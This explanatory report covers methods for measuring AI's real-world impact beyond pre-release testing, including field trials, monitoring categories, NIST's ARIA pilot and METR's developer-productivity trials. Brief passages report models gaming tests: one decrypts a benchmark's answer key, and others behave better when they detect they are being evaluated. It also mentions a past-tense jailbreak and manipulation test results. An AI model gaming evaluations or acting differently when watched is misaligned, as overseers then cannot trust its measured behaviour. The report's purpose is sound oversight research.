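# Measuring the real-world impact of AI beyond pre-release testing

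## What testing before release can and cannot show

The tests that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run before release give a fair picture of what a model can do under controlled conditions, but they don't show what happens once people use the model at work and in their private lives. Measuring the real-world impact of AI means finding out who uses a system and for what, whether it helps or harms them, and what changes around them as a result. Much of the evidence comes from post-deployment measurement, which is any measurement of a system, its use or its effects once the system is at least partly in operation.

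Most pre-release testing takes one of three forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same questions. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. Specialists in fields such as biology or computer security also probe models by hand for skills that a benchmark would miss. This testing can be extensive. The AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one language model under two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, weapons and ordinary professional work. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside evaluators ran the rest.

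Tests before release are most useful for finding dangers that nobody wants to discover in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's testers likewise judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the company kept its biological safeguards on the public version. In another of Anthropic's tests, a variant without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

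### Why good scores leave impact open

Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and performance in the world. Part of this gap comes from chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) both score 80% on a set of 100 tasks. One solves the same 80 tasks every time. The other has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each run, so its chance of solving it five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The score does not distinguish the two agents, though the difference would matter to an employer choosing one. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, make this criticism of agent benchmarks in general and place the field at a "Wright Brothers"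 stage. Testers can partly fix this problem in the laboratory by running every task many times.

Repeating a test does not reveal problems in uses that nobody thought to test. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Millions of users, most without ill intent, will try more phrasings than any test team. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) cite Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that users steered into posting abuse, as a case of unintended use that came to light only after release. They add that people change their behaviour in response to a system, so even a test that matched real use on release day may later stop matching it.

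Companies also usually combine a model with data sources, other software and employees who act on its output, and a failure can start wherever these parts connect. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of AI-written code that passes every functional test but that users misread and apply wrongly. They report that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the AI. Testers have since used simulated users more often, though Tabassi and colleagues consider these poor substitutes for real people.

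Bengio and colleagues cite two findings that illustrate how benchmark scores can miss errors. In the first, researchers who tuned language models to sound warm found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A better laboratory test could have caught these errors, so this finding shows a weakness in those particular benchmarks. The second finding is harder to attribute to the choice of benchmark. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

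### When a model can tell a test from real use

A newer difficulty is that a model can recognise a test and find its answer key. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified a benchmark of hard-to-find web facts while working through it and decrypted the answers. Correct answers obtained this way do not measure skill at searching.

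Many AI models can spot a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a pool of 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best. These models were asked to identify tests, and the evidence is mixed on whether models act on this ability unasked.

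*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was false. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in which a model behaved better when told it was being tested. The task had a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and adding a line that said the task was from a benchmark cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from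 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to explain as noise.

Developers track whether models recognise tests, but they cannot yet say how much this awareness changes behaviour. Writing about Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that it had so far had only modest effects. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked awareness of tests to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the figure comes with almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an easier check, a count of how often the model said it was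 being tested, both in evaluations and on real traffic. The rates were similar except on one test of resistance to attack. The report concedes that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which samples real conversations with older models and has an unreleased model answer them. This removes much of the artificiality of testing before release. But the user in a recorded conversation cannot react to the new answers, so the method shows what the new model would write but not what a person would do with it.

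### Outputs, consequences of use, changes in society

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs. Second-order effects are longer-term consequences that may follow when people use it, and third-order effects are broader changes that may come from AI's role in society. The line between second- and third-order effects is loose (the paper elsewhere counts changes to the workforce as second-order), but the scheme is useful because each order calls for a different kind of study.

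If a chatbot sometimes gives false answers about a vaccine, the share of its answers that are false is a first-order effect, which a benchmark can measure. Whether readers believe the false answers and skip the vaccination is a second-order effect, and measuring it requires studying people. If the false claims then spread through families and online forums until vaccination rates fall across a region, that is a third-order effect, and studies of individual users cannot measure its size. Weidinger and colleagues similarly divide the measurement of misinformation into accuracy, belief and spread.

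The first of these quantities is a poor guide to the others. A chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong may do little damage if its users check with a doctor, while one that gets 1% wrong may do considerable damage if they trust it and repeat what it wrote. A chatbot that makes mistakes could even leave people better informed, if they would otherwise have asked a worse source.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

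That last possibility depends on what would have happened to the same people or places without the AI system, which is called the counterfactual. The effect of the chatbot on a person is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. Every method for measuring impact is a way to credibly estimate the outcome that was not observed.

Comparing users with non-users usually gives a wrong estimate of a chatbot's influence. People who ask a chatbot about vaccines may have already distrusted their doctors, so the two groups would differ even if the chatbot had no influence, which is called a selection effect. A randomized trial removes this effect by assigning access by chance. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce comes from the access.

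Researchers cannot always hold a lottery. Sometimes an outside event does the job for them by changing access for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. That is a natural experiment. Suppose a phone company gives free chatbot access to customers in some towns because its new equipment happened to arrive there first. Surveyors ask adults in both sets of towns, before and after, whether they believe a certain false claim about the vaccine. The numbers here are invented:

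| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with free access | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Towns without | 18% | 22% | +4 points |

Difference-in-differences is the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group, which here is (26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2 percentage points. Looking only at the towns with access would have put the chatbot's effect at 6 points, and comparing the two groups of towns only afterwards would have put it at 4. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the free access. If a local rumour affected only the first group, the estimate would wrongly include the rumour's effect. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

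### Where the agenda came from

Proposals to measure AI in use go back several years. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to build their own capacity to monitor AI's capabilities and effects. That year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others criticized benchmarks that claimed to measure something as vague as general intelligence. By 2023, researchers had more clearly defined a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. A paper led by Laura Weidinger that year distinguished the levels of output, human interaction and wider system.

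Weidinger, Raji and their co-authors brought these ideas together in 2025 and looked to older industries for a model. Drug makers test in stages before approval, yet some side effects appear only in wide use. Reports to a US database helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities issued a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Evidence from use can also improve earlier testing. Another US database revealed medical device failures that differed by patients' race, and these findings informed guidance on whom device trials should include. Aircraft designers run simulations first to avoid risking lives and aircraft. What is worth measuring can also change. Car safety regulators first focused on driver error, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later considered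 pedestrians and cyclists as well. Weidinger and colleagues also stress the importance of institutions. The United States created a federal road-safety agency after a 1966 law, and the agency's monitoring had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

Generative AI differs from drugs in two ways that weaken the analogy. A drug has a listed purpose, whereas developers design generative AI to be open-ended, as the authors acknowledge. A drug also keeps its formula, while new versions of an AI model can appear within months. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 11 November outsiders were experimenting with Fable 5.2, so a year-long study of either may end after most users have moved on. Another objection is that evidence from use arrives after the harm. Even so, the approach has entered official guidance. NIST, the US standards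 agency, sorts monitoring after release into six categories in its report AI 800-4.

Most of the evidence comes from five methods. Field trials randomly assign people to do their usual work with or without an AI system. Uplift studies, often run before release, measure how much access to AI changes what people can do, especially whether it enables novices to acquire dangerous skills. Usage data, from company logs and surveys, show who uses AI and for which tasks. Incident reports record events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, but researchers can calculate a rate from them only if they also know how much the system was used. Long-term follow-up measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years, so it could detect skills that fade slowly when people stop practicing them because AI does the work.

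## Deciding what to measure and which method fits

Suppose a clinic offers patients with high blood pressure an AI assistant that answers their questions between visits, and the director wants to know whether it helps them. "Helps" is too vague to measure, so she has to decide what kind of help she means, what would be a sign of it, and which patients to compare. Those decisions largely determine the method.

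### From a worry to a plan

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a 2026 conference paper, sets out six stages for measuring AI's real-world impact: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that the next stage starts from. The paper's example is a classroom chatbot, but the same stages can be used in clinics.

**Contextualize.** Evaluators ask the people who will live with the system, rather than its developers, what they hope for and fear. They use interviews and workshops because staff often know things that policy documents don't record. At the clinic, patients want to understand their tablets, while nurses worry that someone with chest pain will ask the assistant instead of phoning. The evaluators turn each concern into a construct, so the nurses' worry becomes "over-reliance". A construct is an idea that researchers can't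 observe directly, so they measure it through its signs.

**Identify.** The evaluators choose which signs to measure and which methods to use. For over-reliance, they might count patients who told the assistant about a warning sign but did not contact the clinic within a day. They also fix the sample and the comparison group before anyone has seen a result.

**Represent.** People use the system while the evaluators collect data. Schwartz and her co-authors advise recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their responses extra weight, because enthusiasts' responses would be a poor guide to everyone else's. Recruitment usually falls short of the plan in some way, so the evaluators record every departure from it.

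Raters score the conversations against a written rubric. The evaluators then compare those scores with what patients did and with the results of automated tests of the same situations.

**Learn.** Patients and staff discuss the findings in plain language and help to work out what they mean for the clinic.

**Extend.** The clinic keeps monitoring, because its patients and the assistant will both change, and it uses the findings to start a new round of the first stage. This monitoring is meant to track patterns of use without becoming constant surveillance of individuals.

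The order guards against the common mistake of starting from whatever data the software happens to log. But Schwartz and colleagues concede that the process is slower and more expensive than running benchmarks, and that many teams may not be able to do it alone. The paper uses a classroom to illustrate the process but doesn't report a completed evaluation, so it doesn't show that decisions made this way turn out better.

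### Choosing an outcome and a proxy

In the earlier *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, an account of how the system is supposed to lead to the result. The clinic's theory might be that patients who ask questions and understand the answers will take their tablets more regularly, which will lower their blood pressure and their risk of stroke. Strokes matter most, but one clinic will see too few in a year to detect an effect. The director therefore chooses to measure the share of patients whose blood pressure is below 140/90 after six months. She adds emergency visits as a second outcome, in case the nurses are right.

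Even this can require a large trial. Suppose 55% of patients would reach the target without the assistant and 60% with it. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 1,530 patients in each group. A proxy, something easier to measure that tends to move with the outcome, can cut that number. If the assistant raised the share of patients who collect their prescriptions on time from 50% to 65%, about 170 in each group would be enough, and pharmacy records would show the difference within weeks. Medicine routinely uses proxies. In *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, Waters gives the example of studying how a diagnostic tool changes doctors' decisions as an early sign of whether patients will get better care, but warns that a badly chosen proxy leads people to optimize for the wrong thing.

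A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose the assistant starts reminding patients to collect their prescriptions. More patients collect their tablets, but some of them don't take them. Collecting a prescription used to be a fair sign of taking the medicine, and the reminders have made it a worse one. Random assignment does not fix this, because even from a perfectly run trial the director would learn only that the assistant increased collections, not whether anyone was healthier. Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness, since a patient may be pleased with a reassuring answer that is wrong.

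To check, the clinic could count leftover tablets in a sample of homes, or see whether patients who collect their tablets on time have lower blood pressure. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) separates the accuracy, safety and usefulness of health chatbots' answers, because an answer can be accurate but unsafe, or accurate and safe but too complicated to act on. It cites a review of more than 760 evaluation papers that found too much attention to accuracy and too little to the other two. Most of its authors work for Google, and its framework is mainly for grading the model's output. The paper treats tracking health outcomes as a long-term ideal, partly because different organizations hold the data. The clinic has an advantage over the developer here because it already has the blood pressure readings.

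IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* offers a sensible way to combine outcomes that take a long time to measure with proxies that can be measured quickly. Once the product is stable, evaluators run a full trial that measures both the real outcome and several candidate proxies. They then run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or the new version, and compare the versions on the proxies that tracked the outcome in the trial. They run another full trial when the patients, the product or people's habits have changed enough. Between trials, the proxies can suggest whether a change helped, but not reliably by how much, and only if the new version has no harmful effect that the proxies miss.

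### Choosing the comparison group

Comparing the same patients before and after they start using the assistant would be easiest, but it would overstate the assistant's effect. People tend to enrol when their readings are unusually high, and many of those readings would have come down anyway. Comparing users with non-users would introduce a selection effect, because keen users may also be more likely to take their tablets.

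The clinic therefore offers the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the eligible patients and compares everyone who was offered it, including those who never opened the app, with everyone who was not. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being given access. This measure suits a director who can decide whom to offer the assistant but cannot make anyone use it. A clinic with 400 eligible patients cannot fill two groups of 1,530, so it will need partners, and they will all have to agree on what to measure.

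### What else to watch

A trial designed to measure blood pressure could easily miss a privacy breach or a weekend outage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) describes six categories of monitoring that make a useful checklist. The right-hand column applies each category to the clinic.

| Category | What it covers | A question for the clinic |
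|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are answers about tablets still correct after an update? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Does the assistant respond at weekends? |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people using it | Do patients know when to phone a nurse instead? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Could an outsider read a patient's messages? |
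| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Does the handling of records meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Do some groups of patients benefit less than others? |

NIST staff drafted the categories from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and revised them through three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The categories therefore reflect what practitioners and researchers talk about, which isn't necessarily where systems fail most often.

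The main gap that Rao and colleagues found across all six categories was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Organizations also share too little information about their systems and about incidents. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign of neglect. Participants complained that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users, and one described waiting months for approval to run field studies. For large-scale impacts, the field lacks agreed measures of benefit, and harm spread thinly over thousands of people is hard to capture in incident logs. The report deliberately leaves out economic trends and other society-wide indicators, so a government that wants to measure effects on jobs will need different tools.

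### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has also tried part of this approach in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which tested them at three levels. Model testing ran a fixed set of prompts through each application. In red teaming, people tried to break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task and then filled in a questionnaire.

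The tasks were deliberately harmless. A chatbot that must not reveal television plots stood in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner stood in for the risks of personalized AI, such as harmful bias, and a travel guide for the risk of confident falsehoods. This makes testing safe and inexpensive, but the approach depends heavily on construct validity, because a chatbot that withholds the ending of *Friends* may not protect a medical record as reliably.

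ARIA's field testing is also much weaker than a field trial. NIST itself used the phrase "pseudo-real world conditions" in its 2024 plan. Every tester used an AI application, so there was no comparison group without AI. Testers reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they later cooked it.

The pilot produced 508 annotated conversations and a method for combining them with the questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls this method a measurement tree, with individual ratings at the bottom and each higher level summarizing the one below. In NIST's (2025) published examples, scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean greater risk. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A television chatbot's scores rose across the same three tests, from 2.29 to 3.55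 to 4.29. Testing with fixed prompts evidently gave different results from testing with real people, though model testing used only eight prompts for the meal task and three for television.

In all three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three level scores. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore depends entirely on those eight prompts, and a plain average would have given 4.16. Either rule is defensible, and taking the maximum makes sense if one bad result should worry a buyer. But readers need to see which rule was used, and a tree at least shows them that.

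The pilot showed that the three kinds of testing can feed a single assessment, but it did not measure whether any application improved or damaged anyone's life. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a 2024 red-teaming exercise under ARIA whose results had not been published. ARIA continues, with more emphasis on helping organizations run their own evaluations, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). On 18 September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. A related draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building customized assessments and was open for comment until 6 October.

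### Can two sites compare results?

An evaluation tailored more closely to one clinic may be harder to compare with another clinic's. Schwartz and colleagues argue that their process avoids this trade-off because sites that share constructs and metrics can produce evidence that is comparable across sites and still sensitive to local conditions.

Rao and colleagues list dependence on the use case as a barrier to standard monitoring methods, and a workshop participant said that inconsistent ways of calculating metrics were preventing the development of common tools. NIST warns that the ARIA example scores cannot be compared because each comes from a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues consider their trees currently better suited to describing systems than to ranking them, because the trees lack advanced methods for capturing uncertainty.

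Their mathematics also restricts ranking to trees with the same structure and the same rules for summarizing, and one tree ranks below another only if its score is no higher at any point. Suppose two clinics use identical trees for risk, where lower scores are better. If the first scores 2 on safety and 3 on usefulness and the second scores 3 and 4, the first does better. If the first scores 2 and 5 instead, the clinics can't be ranked until somebody decides how to weigh safety against usefulness.

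Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, wants both general and context-specific evaluation. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future versions of ARIA will let industries adjust scores to their own risk tolerance. Adjusted scores would be more useful to each industry but harder to compare across industries unless the unadjusted scores are published too.

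Whether results can be compared across sites depends partly on the construct. Blood pressure means the same thing in two clinics if both measure it the same way, but over-reliance may not. Suppose one clinic tells patients to phone about any severe headache and another tells them to wait a day. A patient who waits a day because the assistant said to has relied on it too much at the first clinic but followed the rules at the second. The clinics could test for this by having raters from both score the same conversations. If the raters disagree, the clinics can still pool their blood pressure results and report over-reliance separately. *CIRCLE* does not include a test of this kind, so its claim of comparability is plausible but untested.

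### Matching the question to the method

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues match first-order effects to benchmarking, and second- and third-order effects to program evaluation, which studies real-world results. The table below makes finer distinctions, with rough, relative ratings of cost and speed. As IDinsight notes, rigorous trials often take months or years, but some are fast and cheap. The clinic's trial would cost less than most because the clinic already collects the readings.

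| Question | Method | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers correct? | Benchmark or expert review | Low to medium | Hours to weeks | Does not show what people do with the answers |
| Can someone make the system misbehave? | Red teaming | Medium | Days to weeks | Finds failures but not how often they occur in ordinary use |
| Does access give novices dangerous skills? | Uplift study | High | Weeks to months | Safe stand-in tasks may differ from the real danger |
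| Who uses it, and for what? | Usage logs and surveys | Low, given access to data | Days to weeks | Use is not benefit |
| Does access improve people's results? | Field trial | High | Months to years | The tested version may be out of date |
| Is the new version better than the old one? | A/B test with a checked proxy | Low | Days to weeks | The proxy may stop tracking the outcome |
| How often does it cause harm? | Incident reports with a denominator | Medium | Continuous, but slow for rare harms | Many incidents go unreported |
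| Do skills or habits change with long use? | Longitudinal study | High | Months to years | People drop out, and other things change too |
| Has AI changed a region or an occupation? | Natural experiment with difference-in-differences | Low to medium, if records exist | Often years after the change | The groups might have diverged anyway |

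## Running a field trial of AI assistance on real work

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that studies what AI systems can do, ran the best-known field trial of AI assistance. In the trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

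METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and six months later announced that it could not rely on the data. The plan had hardly changed, but the developers had become much less willing to work without AI.

### Deciding what to compare

Anyone planning a trial should begin by writing down the effect as a quantity. METR's was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

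An S of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time, and the 19% slowdown is S = 0.19. Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to, so S is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it.

The planner then chooses whether to randomize tasks, people or whole teams. METR randomized tasks. Each developer listed real jobs from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI before it was randomly assigned to one of those conditions. Every developer worked under both conditions, so a few unusually fast developers could not skew the result, and a small group could yield a usable estimate. But the design assumes that work on one task doesn't affect the next. If a developer uses AI on Monday to understand an unfamiliar file, a no-AI task in the same file on Tuesday will go faster too.

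Randomizing people reduces this problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in which 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI system that answered routine chats by itself, while 345 colleagues handled all their chats unaided. The supervising workers gave more attention to the chats the AI did not handle. If Alibaba had randomized chats instead of workers, each worker's comparison chats would have received some of that extra attention, and the trial would have missed part of the effect.

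When colleagues in one office swap tips and share accounts, the planner may have to randomize whole teams, which takes more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises matching the unit of randomization to the way effects spread between people. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering.

### The control group and the version of the AI

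A trial needs to define its control group as exactly as its AI group. On METR's no-AI tasks, developers could not use generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but they could use search engines, some of which contain AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Alibaba trial that gave some customer-service workers an assistant that suggested replies. The control group kept its usual panel of customer details and searchable library of stock answers. The trial therefore measured the gain over a decent existing system, which is what a company that already has one would want to know.

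The guidelines also call for fixing the model version, because an update halfway through would change the treatment being tested. METR let developers choose their own tools, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. This made the trial more realistic, since developers outside a study also pick their tools, but it means nobody can repeat the trial exactly. Logging the version used on each task would at least let researchers check whether results changed after an update.

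### Choosing an outcome that AI can't inflate

Researchers have no standard measure of a developer's productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures in studies of AI coding assistants; a typical study used about five. Many of these measures can rise without developers getting more done. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have shown a large productivity gain, although METR's timings showed a loss.

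METR avoided this by fixing each task before the coin flip and measuring how long it took to finish, including changes requested in review. Other trials count pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review, but developers can raise that count by splitting the same work into more of them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a review by Lobentanzer (2026), cites trials in which developers with an AI assistant submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, results across randomized trials in ordinary workplaces range from no significant change to a significant rise.

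Measuring how long work takes does not show whether the work was worth doing. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about gains in value separately from gains in speed.

The planner should choose one main outcome, however many the trial measures. If a trial tests a useless tool on 20 independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect (1 − 0.95²⁰).

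### How many people it takes

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as whether a worker finishes a job the same day, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The number z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a 5% risk. The number z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for 80%. If 50% of workers would succeed without AI and 60% with it, then

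n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

Halving the difference between the success rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. The clinic with the blood-pressure assistant therefore needed about 1,530 patients per group to detect a rise from 55% to 60%.

The table starts from the same example and changes one condition at a time.

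| Condition | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% against 60%, 5% risk of a false alarm, 80% power | 385 |
| Risk of a false alarm cut to 0.5% | 653 |
| Only half of those with access use the AI, so the rates are 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| Teams of 20 randomized together | About 750 |

The guidelines recommend the 0.5% risk threshold for new claims about AI's effects. The last row is for a trial in which 5% of the variation in results lies between teams rather than within them, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. According to the guidelines, finding out whether AI helps novices more than experts takes a trial about four times the size needed for the average effect.

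The formula doesn't apply directly to METR's design, which measured time and observed each developer repeatedly. METR also made better use of its small sample by using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. Judging by these forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The raw times differed by 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%. An adjustment that large is uncomfortable, but the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI. If METR had collected the forecasts afterwards, the results could have influenced them.

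### Registering the plan and checking who used what

Before the first participant starts, the researchers file a dated copy of the trial plan in a public registry. The plan states the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the subgroups to compare. The researchers may still depart from it, but readers can then see where they did.

METR also collected predictions from outsiders. On average, 34 economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. These predictions made it hard to claim later that the slowdown had been obvious.

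During the trial, someone has to check whether people follow their assignments. Developers in METR's trial usually recorded their screens. Reviewers found 3 cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and no AI use in about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. The main analysis should still keep every task or person in its randomly assigned group, because dropping those who ignored the AI would bring back a selection effect.

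### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI tools didn't pick up unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

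The evidence was against six explanations, including that developers were using an unfamiliar code editor. It was unclear on nine others, including that some developers overused AI because they were in an experiment. METR warns that the trial was too small to test these explanations separately, so they are best read as informed guesses.

The gap between belief and measurement is better supported than any of the explanations, and it also appears in medicine. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians with AI note-taking tools, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Their impressions had no overall association with the measured change. People can also underestimate the benefit. In a trial on a standard programming exercise, developers with AI finished 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%.

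The 19% figure describes developers who had unusually little need of AI tools, using those available from February to June 2025, so it is not a current estimate of how AI affects developers. METR expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### How the second trial went wrong

The second trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. But the confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so either group could have had no speed-up. METR was more concerned that the developers and tasks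 in the trial were unrepresentative.

Some developers refused to join or stay because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay away, so the trial lost the people who might have shown the largest gains.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Withholding tasks for this reason can lower the measured time saving. In a made-up example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut 60 of them to 1.9 hours and the other 40 to one hour, an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the average saving on the remaining tasks is 16%. If the developer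 withholds all 40, it is 5%. The coin flip doesn't correct for this because it randomizes only the tasks that developers submit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with slow work. The pay cut also makes the trials harder to compare. AI slowed down the original group of 16 developers and apparently sped up the 10 who returned, but the other six were missing from the later trial, and the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks had all changed.

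Timing tasks was also a problem because, by late 2025, some developers were running several AI agents at once. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes, and come back to check the result. The task took 10 minutes of attention and 50 minutes from start to finish, and it is not obvious which to report. METR (2026) also reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI came out too low.

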